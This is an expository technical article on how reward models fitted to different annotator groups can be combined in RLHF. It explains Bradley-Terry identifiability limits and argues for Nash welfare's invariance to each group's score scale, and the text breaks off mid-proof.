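# Reward model identifiability and the scale invariance of Nash welfare

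## Reward models, groups of annotators and three ways to combine them

A reward model is a function, learned from human judgements, that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers of language models use one in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of responses, the developer fits the reward model to their choices, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the annotators belong to groups with different views, the developer can fit a separate reward model to each group and combine the scores by adding them, multiplying them or taking the lowest. Which combination makes sense depends partly on ethics and partly on identifiability, which is whether data determine a quantity uniquely. Identifiability matters here because scores fitted to comparisons have no natural zero and no unit that all groups share.

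### From comparisons to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest edition September 2026) divides the procedure into three steps. The developer trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects human comparisons and fits a reward model to them, and finally optimises the language model against that reward model. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and about 31,000 for the final step. Current systems go through many more rounds of training, including reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer. Preference training still shapes tone, format and other hard-to-quantify qualities on which people can reasonably differ.

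*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example of a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, an older model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The label records only which answer won, not by how much.

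To get from such labels to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model: the chance of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference of their scores. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$ and $y'$,

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by one point wins about 73% of comparisons, by two points about 88%, and by three points about 95%.

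Fitting means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Each comparison adds a loss of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. The loss is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it two points below. Minimizing the total loss therefore tends to raise the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. The reward model is normally a pretrained language model whose output layer is replaced by a small component that produces a single number, so it can score responses that no annotator saw.

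The language model enters the last step as a policy, a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. Training looks for the policy with the highest average score, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before preference training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

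KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The penalty is needed because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. Without it, a policy can find responses that score well by exploiting the reward model's mistakes but are no better. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues give as

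$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that rises exponentially with its score. With $\beta = 1$, a one-point lead multiplies a response's odds against a rival by about 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$ the same lead multiplies them by about 22,000. So the size of the gaps between scores matters in training as well as their order, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that errors which look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy when the penalty is weak.

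### Why fit a reward model to each group

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the standard pipeline as fitting one reward model to everyone's pooled judgements. That is sensible if annotators share a view and differ only through slips of attention, but often they don't. PRISM gathered feedback from 1,500 participants in 75 countries and found that preferences depended on the person and the context. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), 1,095 participants from the United States and Germany gave 27,375 ratings of model responses. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservative participants rated them 27.9% higher for emotional awareness than liberal participants did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. Some of these gaps may reflect how people use a rating scale rather than what they think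 of the responses, but models fine-tuned on different groups' preferences also behaved differently.

When annotators have different preferences, fitting one reward model to all of them settles the disagreement by some rule. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. This voting rule tends to favour broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones. It may be a decent rule, but a developer who pools the data adopts it by default.

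Pooling can also hide a compromise. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three alternatives. Half the population scores A, B and C at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half scores them at 0, 1/2 and 1. When their comparisons are pooled, every pair splits fifty-fifty, so the fitted reward model cannot distinguish B from the other two, and a tie-break or sampling noise may select A or C. Keeping the two halves separate shows that B is the only alternative that neither half scores at zero. Selecting B still requires a rule that takes this into account, because the plain sum of the two halves' scores is 1 for all three alternatives.

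A group is a set of annotators whose comparisons the developer keeps together and uses to fit a separate reward model. (Some papers say "party", and Zhong and colleagues allow a party to be a single person.) Fitting each group separately leaves each reward model with fewer comparisons to learn from. Zhong and colleagues therefore assume that the groups' reward functions share a common structure, estimate that structure from everyone's data, and let groups differ only in how they weigh its parts. They tested this joint fitting in a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, where each party supplied at least 150 comparisons in the smallest runs and at least 3,000 in the largest. Joint fitting came closer to the best achievable policy than fully separate fitting did. Pooling everyone's comparisons to fit a single reward model stayed well short of that policy even at the largest sample sizes,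 including when every party had equal weight in the pool. They built the simulation around clusters that disagree, so it shows how pooling can fail but not how often it fails this badly with real annotators.

Separate reward models could also give each group its own personalised assistant. Serving all the groups with a single policy is harder and requires a rule for combining the models. Somebody must also decide beforehand which groups to recognise and how much each should count. Zhong and colleagues take both as given and weight their parties equally.

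### Three welfare rules

The bridge from scores to welfare is the value of a policy, the average score a group gives to the responses that the policy produces. For group $g$ with reward model $R_g$,

$$V_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R_g(x,y)\big].$$

With $n$ groups, each policy has $n$ values, and a welfare rule turns them into one number so that policies can compete.

Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the values or, what comes to the same thing when the number of groups is fixed, their average:

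$$W_{\text{U}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{g} V_g(\pi).$$

A point gained by any group counts the same as a point gained by any other, however well or badly each is doing.

Nash welfare takes its name from the mathematician John Nash and his theory of bargaining. It multiplies the groups' gains, and a gain needs a level to start from. That level is the zero point $d_g$, which bargaining theory calls the disagreement point, meaning what a party gets if no agreement comes about:

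$$W_{\text{N}}(\pi) = \Big(\prod_{g} \big(V_g(\pi) - d_g\big)\Big)^{1/n}.$$

The $n$-th root turns the product into a geometric mean without changing any ranking. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that in machine learning the designer has to specify the fallback $d_g$ for each party but usually leaves it implicit. Many papers omit $d_g$ from the formula, which amounts to setting $d_g = 0$.

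Maximin welfare, or egalitarian welfare, is the value of the group with the lowest value:

$$W_{\text{M}}(\pi) = \min_{g} V_g(\pi).$$

Gains to anyone else count for nothing until the worst-off group has caught up.

A case from Halpern and colleagues shows how the product parts from the sum. One response gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal. For one person from each half, the products are 4 and 3, so Nash welfare favours the even outcome, and maximin does too. (Nash welfare is a different thing from "Nash learning from human feedback", a training method that looks for an equilibrium in a game between policies. Only the name is shared.)

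A developer can average each group's scores over the policy's outputs and then combine the groups, or combine the groups' scores for each output and then average. Both orders give the same result if the groups are combined by averaging, so a utilitarian developer can merge the reward models into one and train as usual. The order matters for the other methods. Under Nash welfare, for example, the product of the groups' averages generally differs from the average of their products. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) covers both orders and recommends averaging first when a policy will run many times, as a deployed language model does. The formulas above also average first.

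All three rules belong to one family, the power means. For positive gains $v_1, \dots, v_n$ and an exponent $p$,

$$M_p(v) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{g} v_g^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

At $p = 1$ the power mean is the ordinary average. The formula is undefined at $p = 0$, but it has a limit there. When $p$ is close to 0, $v^p$ is close to $1 + p\log v$, so the bracket is close to one plus $p$ times the average logarithm. Raising this to the power $1/p$ gives, in the limit, the exponential of the average logarithm, which is the geometric mean. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the term with the smallest gain dominates the others, and the limit is the minimum. Lowering $p$ therefore gives more weight to whoever has least. As $p$ rises above 1 towards infinity, the limit is the maximum, so only the best-off voter counts. *Optimal Voting* (2026) includes this rule mainly because it is a special case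 of the power mean, and describes it as largely representing unfairness.

Researchers already train language models with members of this family. *TriAlign* (2026) maximises the logarithm of a product of rewards across social groups, because plain averaging could make the policy favour majority or high-performing groups. It adds a small positive constant to each reward for numerical stability. Other researchers have trained models to maximise the reward of the worst-off group.

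### Two groups and three responses

Suppose that for some prompt there are three possible responses, P, Q and S, where S is what the reference policy gives. Two groups of equal weight have each had a reward model fitted to their comparisons, with these scores:

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Q | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
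| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Since S scores 0 for both groups, the scores of P and Q are also gains over the model before preference training. Both groups would prefer a change from S, but they disagree about which one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators in Group 1 choose P over Q about 86% of the time, while those in Group 2 choose Q over P about 73% of the time.

If the developer must choose one response, utilitarian welfare selects P, by 4.0 to 3.2, and so does Nash welfare, by 3.0 to 2.4. Maximin welfare selects Q, because the worse-off group gets 1.2 under Q and only 1.0 under P. In the power-mean family, P and Q tie at $p = -1$, the harmonic mean, where both score 1.5. Larger exponents select P, and smaller ones select Q.

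A policy can also mix responses. Giving P two-thirds of the time and Q the rest would raise the Nash product slightly, to 3.2. Zhong and colleagues restrict their guarantees for the three welfare rules to policies that give one fixed response per prompt, and using a single response here also keeps the arithmetic simple.

Every verdict in the table depends on numbers from two separate fitting procedures. Which verdicts would stay the same if one group's numbers had a different unit or zero point?

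## What pairwise comparisons fix and what they leave open

That depends on which units and zero points the annotators' choices leave open. A group's comparisons give information about the size of the gaps between its scores, though only relative to how randomly its members choose, and none about where the zero point lies.

### The zero point

Suppose a developer has fitted a reward model $r_g$ to the comparisons of group $g$. Choose any number $c_g(x)$ for each prompt $x$ and add it to the group's scores for all responses to that prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, so the constant cancels:

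$$\big(r_g(x,y)+c_g(x)\big)-\big(r_g(x,y')+c_g(x)\big)=r_g(x,y)-r_g(x,y').$$

The shifted scores predict exactly the same choices as the originals, and no amount of further data can favour one set over the other. No other change to the scores has this property. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so each choice probability corresponds to a single difference,

$$r_g(x,y)-r_g(x,y')=\log\frac{P_g(y\succ y'\mid x)}{1-P_g(y\succ y'\mid x)},$$

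and two sets of scores with the same differences throughout can differ only by a constant for each prompt.

Statisticians therefore set the level of the scores by convention. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives two common conventions: make the scores sum to zero, or give one chosen item a score of zero. The table of P, Q and S used the second, with S at zero for both groups. Under the first, Group 1 would have 1.6, -0.2 and -1.4, and Group 2 would have 0, 1 and -1, but every predicted choice would stay the same. A reward model trained without a convention still outputs definite scores, but their level depends on the network's starting weights and the details of training.

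With a single reward model, the shift leaves the trained policy unchanged, because it multiplies the exponential factor of every response to a prompt by the same amount, which the normalising term $Z(x)$ absorbs. With several groups, each group $g$ has its own constants $c_g(x)$, which shift its value for every policy by the average of $c_g(x)$ over prompts. Nothing in the data links one group's average to another's.

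The constants can vary from prompt to prompt because annotators normally compare two answers to the same prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, see no inherent advantage in that restriction and also study comparisons between answers to different prompts. These comparisons would fix the constants for different prompts relative to each other. One constant per group would still be undetermined, because no annotator's choice compares Group 1's satisfaction with Group 2's.

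### Which gaps the data reach

The formula gives the difference directly only for pairs that somebody compared. For other pairs, we add the differences along a chain of comparisons. If Group 1 compared P with Q and Q with S, its leads of 1.8 and 1.2 imply a lead of 3.0 for P over S, even if nobody compared those two. Fang and colleagues give the general condition, which is that lines between compared pairs must connect all the items into a single network. If the network has separate pieces, each piece has its own constant.

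Adding score differences along a chain also assumes something about how people choose. With $n$ responses there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, each with its own choice probability, but the model has only $n-1$ free differences with which to fit them. No set of scores could fit a group that usually preferred P to Q, Q to S and S to P. The data therefore identify a difference only if the Bradley-Terry model is right.

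The comparisons used to train reward models are far from forming a connected network. As Sun and colleagues point out, annotators typically compare each response only once, which gives half as many comparisons as responses and leaves isolated pairs. The reward model puts these pairs on a common scale by computing scores from features that the texts share. If the score is a weighted sum of features, the comparisons determine the weights once the feature differences between compared responses point in enough independent directions. Large neural networks have no such simple condition, and comparing scores across isolated pairs is only as reliable as the network's generalisation.

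Even when the network of comparisons is connected, a finite sample may not produce usable scores. Fang and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 proof that finite best-fitting scores exist only if, however the items are split into two sets, each set contains an item that beat one in the other. Suppose Group 1 compares each pair ten times. About 13% of the time, P wins all twenty of its comparisons, and raising its score then always improves the fit. In a dataset of isolated pairs, every response has either only wins or only losses, so the dataset fails Ford's condition.

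Developers can keep such scores finite with regularisation, which adds a penalty for large values, or by stopping training early, but either choice affects the unit. For a single pair compared once, where $d$ is the gap between the two scores, minimising the usual loss plus a penalty of $0.05\,d^2$ gives a gap of about 1.6. With a penalty ten times weaker, the gap is about 3.4. With no penalty, gradient descent from zero widens the gap for as long as it runs. In the limit of small steps, the gap after training time $t$ satisfies $d+e^{d}=1+t$, so it is about 2.2 at $t=10$ and 4.6 at $t=100$. In a real reward model, shared features and contradictory labels limit how far any one gap can grow, so the effect may be much smaller than in this toy case. Still, two groups could end up with different units just because they have different amounts of data.

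### Utility divided by temperature

As long as the logistic curve is fixed, the data identify the score differences in a fitted Bradley-Terry model, including their scale, but leave the zero open. Tripling all of a group's scores would turn a lead of one point into a lead of three, which predicts a different choice rate, so with enough comparisons the data rule out one of the two.

They do not identify what lies behind the differences. Imagine that an annotator has a utility $u$ for each response, that a random disturbance adds to each utility at the moment of choice, and that the annotator picks the larger total. If the disturbances are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with spread $\tau$, the choice probability is

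$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{u(x,y)-u(x,y')}{\tau}\right).$$

The spread $\tau$ is the temperature, which measures how random the group's choices are. Sun and colleagues note that constants of this kind can be absorbed into the utilities. The usual fit does this, so its score is $u/\tau$, apart from the shift. Multiplying the utilities and the temperature by the same number changes nothing observable. One point of fitted score is thus a utility difference equal to $\tau$, and a three-point lead may come from a strong preference or from low randomness in the group's choices.

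Suppose the members of Group 2, who choose Q over P 73% of the time, still want each option as much as before but start choosing with a third of the randomness, perhaps because they know the subject better or have more time. They now choose Q 95% of the time, Q's fitted lead over P grows from one point to three, and the group's scores for P, Q and S become 3, 6 and 0. A developer who sees only the choices cannot tell this change from a tripling of the group's utilities, and so cannot say how many of Group 1's points equal one of Group 2's.

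Pairwise comparisons can fix the relative sizes of advantages within a group. Whatever Group 2's temperature, Q's advantage over S is twice P's, provided that the same temperature applies to all the group's choices. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, write that binary choices convey only the direction of a preference, and they use response times and similar signals to infer its strength. This is true of a single choice, but over many choices, the frequency of a preference also indicates its strength relative to the noise, as long as there is some noise. If annotators never wavered, every frequency would be 0% or 100%, and the sizes of the gaps could not be measured.

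Even the ratio of two gaps within one group depends partly on the choice of a logistic curve. Sun and colleagues also describe an older alternative, in which the difference between the disturbances follows a normal distribution. If that distribution has a standard deviation of 1, choice rates of 73% and 95% correspond to leads of about 0.62 and 1.67. The ratio of these leads is 2.7, compared with 3 under the logistic curve.

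A reward model only has to put responses in the right order if its job is to pick the best of several candidates for one group. Adding two groups' scores or training with a KL penalty also uses the sizes of the gaps between scores. Sun and colleagues' argument that developers needn't worry about what comparisons leave open, because only the order matters, therefore holds only in the first case.

The scale problem is older than language models. Econometricians use the same model of utility plus random noise to study how people choose between products or ways of travelling, and Fang and colleagues connect the Gumbel version to the random utility models that McFadden described in 1973. A coefficient in such a model, such as the one for price, is the strength of a taste divided by the spread of the noise. Two populations with identical tastes can therefore have different coefficients. If one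 population's coefficients are all three times the other's, its noise could be a third as large or its tastes three times as strong. The analyst can attribute the whole difference to noise only by assuming that the tastes are the same.

### Disagreement inside a group

A second source of scale has nothing to do with how carefully anyone chooses. Suppose that 90% of a group's members put one response three points above another, while the remaining 10% put it three points below. The average difference is $0.9\times3-0.1\times3=2.4$. The share of choices that go to the first response is

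$$0.9\,\sigma(3)+0.1\,\sigma(-3)\approx0.862,$$

and the Bradley-Terry difference that produces 86.2% is about 1.83. The fit understates the average by nearly a quarter, because the logistic curve flattens out. Once someone chooses a response 95% of the time, a stronger preference can hardly raise the figure, while each dissenter pulls it down by a lot.

The discrepancy grows as preferences get stronger. If the two camps had differences of +10 and -10, the average would be 8, but the fitted difference could not exceed $\log(0.9/0.1)\approx2.2$ and would depend almost entirely on the sizes of the camps. The fit can even get the sign wrong. If 60% of members favour the first response by three points and 40% favour the second by five, the average is -0.2, in favour of the second response, yet the first wins 57% of choices and the fitted difference is +0.3.

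Halpern and colleagues state the general result. If annotators' rewards can differ freely and the curve that turns reward differences into choice probabilities isn't a straight line, populations with different average rewards can produce identical win rates, even with only two responses. A united group with a difference of 1.83 would also choose the first response 86.2% of the time. (All these averages assume that the members' own points are comparable, so the problem of the common unit also arises inside each group.)

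A divided group thus resembles a careless one, and *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines a further possibility, that some annotators may have had no preference and the form made them pick a side. An even split could come from lasting disagreement, hidden ties or a mixture of the two. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly does not treat a fitted scale as an estimate of annotation noise, since disagreement can also come from vague instructions or legitimate differences in preference. A group's low score range could therefore reflect weak preferences, random choices or internal division, and the developer would want to treat these differently.

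### Assumptions that separate weights from temperature

More structure can separate preference from noise. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, personalise models by describing each user, or group of like-minded users, through weights on reward dimensions that everyone shares. For stories, the dimensions include coherence, surprise and imagery. If $d$ lists the differences between two responses on these dimensions and $w$ lists the weights, the log-odds of a choice are $w\cdot d/\tau$. Comparisons determine only the coefficients $b=w/\tau$, which is the same ambiguity as before. Shen and colleagues then require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, and this gives

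$$\tau=\frac{1}{\sum_k b_k},\qquad w=\tau\,b.$$

With two dimensions, coefficients of 3 and 1 imply a temperature of 0.25 and weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Coefficients of 0.5 and 1.5 imply a temperature of 0.5 and weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The method has to estimate the temperature because Shen and colleagues rescale the differences so that $w\cdot d$ always lies between -1 and 1. If the temperature were fixed at 1, every choice probability would fall between 27% and 73%, however decisive the user was.

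The separation also requires comparisons that vary in enough ways. If the paired responses never differ in imagery, the choices between them provide no information about its weight. Shen and colleagues used 29 reward dimensions for summaries of radiology reports. Since the weights must sum to one, they can vary in 28 independent directions, and ten comparisons inform at most ten of these. Estimates in the remaining directions depend on the assumed prior distribution. The choices bear directly on the weights divided by temperature. In simulations that followed the method's own model and prior, its 90% intervals for that quantity contained the true values 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25.

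Whether the resulting unit is common to all groups depends on the constraint. Weights that sum to one give every group the same total amount of concern. If a group cares little about any of the dimensions, its coefficients will be small, and this constraint attributes their small size to noise. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) uses a different constraint. It represents each voter's preferences by a list of weights and fixes the list's geometric length at one. If one group has coefficients (4, 0) and another has (2, 2), weights that sum to one give both groups a temperature of 0.25, and their fitted points are worth the same. Weights of length one give temperatures of 0.25 and about 0.35, so a point is worth 1.4 times as much in the second group as in the first. The units used to measure the dimensions matter in the same way, and Shen and colleagues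 standardise these by convention. Either constraint may be a reasonable way to treat groups alike, but we can't tell from comparisons which one is correct.

### When the group labels are missing

The analysis so far has relied on Zhong and colleagues' assumption that the developer knows which group made each comparison. Many datasets lack that information. Ge and colleagues observe that developers typically do not keep annotator identifiers, so each person contributes about one bit of anonymous information.

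No method that uses only pooled win rates can reliably pick the compromise, however many comparisons it has. In the example from Zhong and colleagues, two halves of a population have opposed preferences, so every pair splits evenly when they are pooled, and B is the compromise. Every pair also splits evenly if half the population scores B, A and C at 1, 1/2 and 0 and the other half reverses those scores, but then the compromise is A. A population in which everyone is indifferent gives the same data too.

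Labels allow a more precise use of the same choices. *Direct alignment* methods train the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) constructs a loss for cases where every type of user has judged the same pair. It keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. That sounds wasteful, but under the Bradley-Terry model it recovers the average reward difference, because for independent choices

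$$\log\frac{P(\text{all choose }y)}{P(\text{all choose }y')}=\sum_g\big(r_g(x,y)-r_g(x,y')\big).$$

For P and Q, one annotator from each group would both choose P about 23.1% of the time and both choose Q about 10.4% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio of these two percentages is 0.8, which is P's lead in the table's sum column. The ratio leaves out the other two-thirds of the judgements, where the annotators disagree. The result is still a sum of utilities that are each divided by a different temperature, so it depends on the ratio between the groups' units, which remains undetermined.

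Pooled comparisons can sometimes reveal the groups even without labels. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a population consists of two types, each following a Bradley-Terry model, the win rates among five or more items almost always determine both types' scores and their shares. Two types with $n$ items have $2(n-1)$ free score differences plus one unknown share. Five is a natural threshold because four items give seven unknowns but only six win rates, while five give nine unknowns and ten win rates.

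The theorem holds "almost always", but one exception matters here. If two equally large groups hold exactly opposite scores, every pair splits evenly, however many items there are. Such exact symmetry is unlikely, but identifying the types in a population close to it would presumably take an enormous sample. The theorem also assumes perfect knowledge of the win rates for all pairs, which isolated comparisons of language-model responses do not provide. It recovers the types only up to their order, so the developer would learn that two groups exist but not who belongs to each.

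### One comparison per annotator, or two

The developer can often ask each annotator two questions and link the answers, even if the annotator stays anonymous. In the example where B is the compromise, suppose the developer asks everyone to choose between A and B and then between B and C. Those who like A best tend to pick A and then B, and the other half tend to pick B and then C. Under the Bradley-Terry model with the scores given, 26.5% of annotators choose A over B and B over C, compared with 25% if everyone is indifferent and 22.2% if A is the compromise. Each question on its own still splits evenly in all three populations. The three percentages are close because the scores are close together relative to the noise. By a rough calculation, it would take more than 3,000 annotators to put 26.5% two standard errors above 25%. If annotators always chose the option they preferred, the figure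 would be 50% when B is the compromise and 0% when A is.

Ge and colleagues turn this into general theorems. They assume that a voter's utility for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, that the vector of weights has length one, and that the designer can find a pair of responses whose features differ in any desired direction. One comparison per voter then identifies the average of the voters' weights, and hence the response with the highest average utility, but not how the weights vary around that average, which matters for any rule that takes inequality into account. Two comparisons per voter, or one that also records whether the preference is strong, identify the whole distribution of weights.

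The positive result for a single comparison seems to conflict with the finding that win rates do not determine average reward. A short calculation explains the difference. Let $\theta$ be a voter's weights and let $q$ be the difference in features between two responses, so that the voter answers $+1$ if $\theta\cdot q$ is positive and $-1$ otherwise. Draw $q$ at random from all directions and average the product of $q$ and the answer. The parts of $q$ at right angles to $\theta$ cancel, which leaves

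$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[q\,\operatorname{sign}(\theta\cdot q)\big]=\kappa\,\theta$$

with a positive constant $\kappa$ that is the same for every voter. Averaging over voters then gives the average weights, up to that constant. But a voter with utilities twice as large would give identical answers. The calculation yields average welfare only because Ge and colleagues have set every voter's weights to the same length, whereas Halpern and colleagues let the sizes vary.

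The negative result follows from the symmetry of opposing views. Suppose half the voters cluster around some $\theta$ and the other half are their mirror image around $-\theta$. Any single comparison splits them evenly, whatever $\theta$ is, so we cannot tell from one answer per voter which issue divides the population or whether a particular response has both strong supporters and strong opponents. With two answers from the same voter, we can see which preferences go together.

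According to Halpern and colleagues, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis reached a similar conclusion for annotators who choose with Bradley-Terry noise. They found that one comparison per annotator cannot support the more egalitarian rules, while two can identify the distribution of annotators under mild structural conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes them as proposing ternary or otherwise richer feedback because binary labels can irreversibly mix the signals of different subpopulations. Halpern and colleagues also cite work by Cherapanamjeri and co-authors showing that asking for the best of three responses gives essentially complete identification, again under structural conditions.

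These results assume unlimited data and simple models of utility, and they don't establish how many annotators a large reward model would need. They are still a strong reason to keep an anonymous identifier with each comparison, since storing one takes little effort and a developer cannot reconstruct it later. A second comparison does not supply a unit of utility. Ge and colleagues extend their results for repeated questions to noisy choices, but they still assume that all voters' weight vectors have equal length, and two annotators who differ only in how much they care would still be indistinguishable.

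## The case for Nash welfare: no common unit is needed

If comparisons cannot show whether one group's point is worth as much as another's, a developer can look for a common unit elsewhere or use a welfare rule that doesn't need one, such as Nash welfare. The idea goes back to *The Bargaining Problem*, in which Nash (1950) asked how much two people should each expect to gain from a deal when several deals are possible. A person's choices among gambles determine their utility function except for its zero and its unit. Nash set the zero at the outcome in which the two fail to cooperate, and looked for a solution that would be the same whatever unit each person's utility is measured in.

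Later writers value the product for the same reason. Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, a textbook chapter on collective welfare, considers this a large advantage where utility measures subjective tastes. Zhong and colleagues make Nash welfare their main example because a party cannot dominate the outcome just because its scores are on a larger scale. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) see a more practical benefit in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, where they train agents to serve several users at once. They imagine a delivery company whose agent neglects some locations, then starts to neglect others when engineers raise the reward for serving the first ones. They argue that with Nash welfare, nobody needs to tune the relative sizes of the rewards.

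### Tripling one group's scores

Write $G_g(\pi)=V_g(\pi)-d_g$ for the gain of group $g$, which presupposes a fixed zero point $d_g$. Now multiply all the scores of one group $k$ by a positive number $a$. The group's value under every policy grows by the factor $a$, and so does its zero point, since both are in the same unit. Its gain becomes $a\,G_k(\pi)$, and the product of all the gains becomes

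$$a\,G_k(\pi)\prod_{g\neq k}G_g(\pi)=a\prod_{g}G_g(\pi).$$

The factor $a$ is the same for every policy, so it does not change which policy has the larger product. The same argument applies to each of the other groups, with a different factor for each. Since a fitted score is utility divided by temperature, a group's temperature does not affect the ranking, as long as the group has only one. If Group 2's annotators chose more randomly on medical questions than on recipes, no single factor would relate their fitted scores to their utilities, and the proof would not apply.

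Here are the three rules applied to the responses P and Q, before and after tripling Group 2's scores:

| Rule | P, original | Q, original | P, tripled | Q, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.0 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Product | 3.0 | 2.4 | 9.0 | 7.2 |
| Lowest | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

The utilitarian choice changes from P to Q, and the maximin choice changes from Q to P. Nash welfare selects P both times.

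The same holds if the policy may randomise. Suppose it gives P with probability $t$ and Q otherwise. The gains are $1.2+1.8t$ for Group 1 and $2-t$ for Group 2, and their product is

$$(1.2+1.8t)(2-t)=2.4+2.4t-1.8t^2,$$

which is largest at $t=2/3$. After the tripling, Group 2's gain is $6-3t$, so the product is three times as large at every $t$ and still peaks at $2/3$. Utilitarian welfare goes from always giving P to always giving Q. Maximin welfare, which here equalises the two gains, gives P two-sevenths of the time before the tripling and all of the time after it.

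Moulin describes Nash welfare as a sensible compromise between the sum and the egalitarian rule, and in both cases the probability it gives P lies between theirs. Rachmilevitch (2023), in *The Nash bargaining solution*, shows that Nash welfare always falls between the other two rules for two parties, but not always for three. Suppose three people share chances of winning a prize worth 10 to the first, 4 to the second and 1 to the third. The second person's expected gain is 0 under the sum, about 0.74 under the egalitarian rule, which equalizes gains, and 1.33 under Nash welfare, which gives everyone a one-third chance. Scale invariance is therefore a stronger argument for Nash welfare than its position between the other two rules.

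Fan and colleagues calculate the geometric mean for each run of the agent and then average over runs, so that a policy cannot count as fair if every run gives everything to one user. Rescaling a user's rewards multiplies the geometric mean of every run by the same factor, so the invariance also holds when the averaging comes last. With P and Q, the best policy under this method would always give P, before and after the tripling.

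This argument covers only distortions that multiply a group's scores by a constant. Taking the square root of Group 1's scores keeps its responses in the same order, but P now scores about 1.73 with Group 1 and Q about 1.10. The products are then 1.73 and 2.19, so Nash welfare selects Q. Shapley (1967) argued in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* that a ranking of preferences is not enough for bargaining theory, because bargainers must decide how badly they want each thing. Nash welfare needs the relative sizes of the gaps between each group's scores, and comparisons supply those if the Bradley-Terry model is right.

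### Why no other power mean is immune

Multiply Group 2's gains by $a$ and compare P with Q under the power mean with exponent $p$. For any $p$ other than 0, the two tie when

$$3^p+a^p=1.2^p+(2a)^p,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad a^p=\frac{3^p-1.2^p}{2^p-1}.$$

The numerator and denominator always have the same sign, so exactly one positive value of $a$ produces a tie, and the verdict changes as $a$ passes it. For the sum the value is 1.8. For the harmonic mean it is 1, which is why P and Q tied there in the original units. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches 1.2, the value for maximin. At $p=0$, the comparison is between logarithms:

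$$\log 3+\log a\quad\text{against}\quad\log 1.2+\log 2+\log a.$$

Now $\log a$ appears on both sides and cancels. The same calculation works for any two policies on which two groups disagree, so the ranking under every power mean except the product depends on the ratio between the groups' units.

Zhong and colleagues call the property *independence of individual scales*, meaning that multiplying any one party's utilities by a positive constant does not change the solution. Moulin uses a weaker condition, *independence of common scale*, to derive the power means. It only requires the ranking to stay the same when everyone's utility is multiplied by the same number, as in a change from dollars to cents. Separately fitted reward models each have their own unit, and the weaker condition does not guarantee that combining them gives the same result when only one model's unit changes.

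Moulin states a further result, that no collective utility function of any kind, inside or outside the power-mean family, has this independence except the product. The proof is short if we also assume that the rule treats groups alike and counts a larger gain for any group as an improvement. Take two groups. Because the rule treats them alike, gains of $(a,1)$ are as good as gains of $(1,a)$. Multiply Group 2's gain by $b$ in both cases. By independence of individual scales the two must remain equally good, so

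$$(a,b)\sim(1,ab).$$

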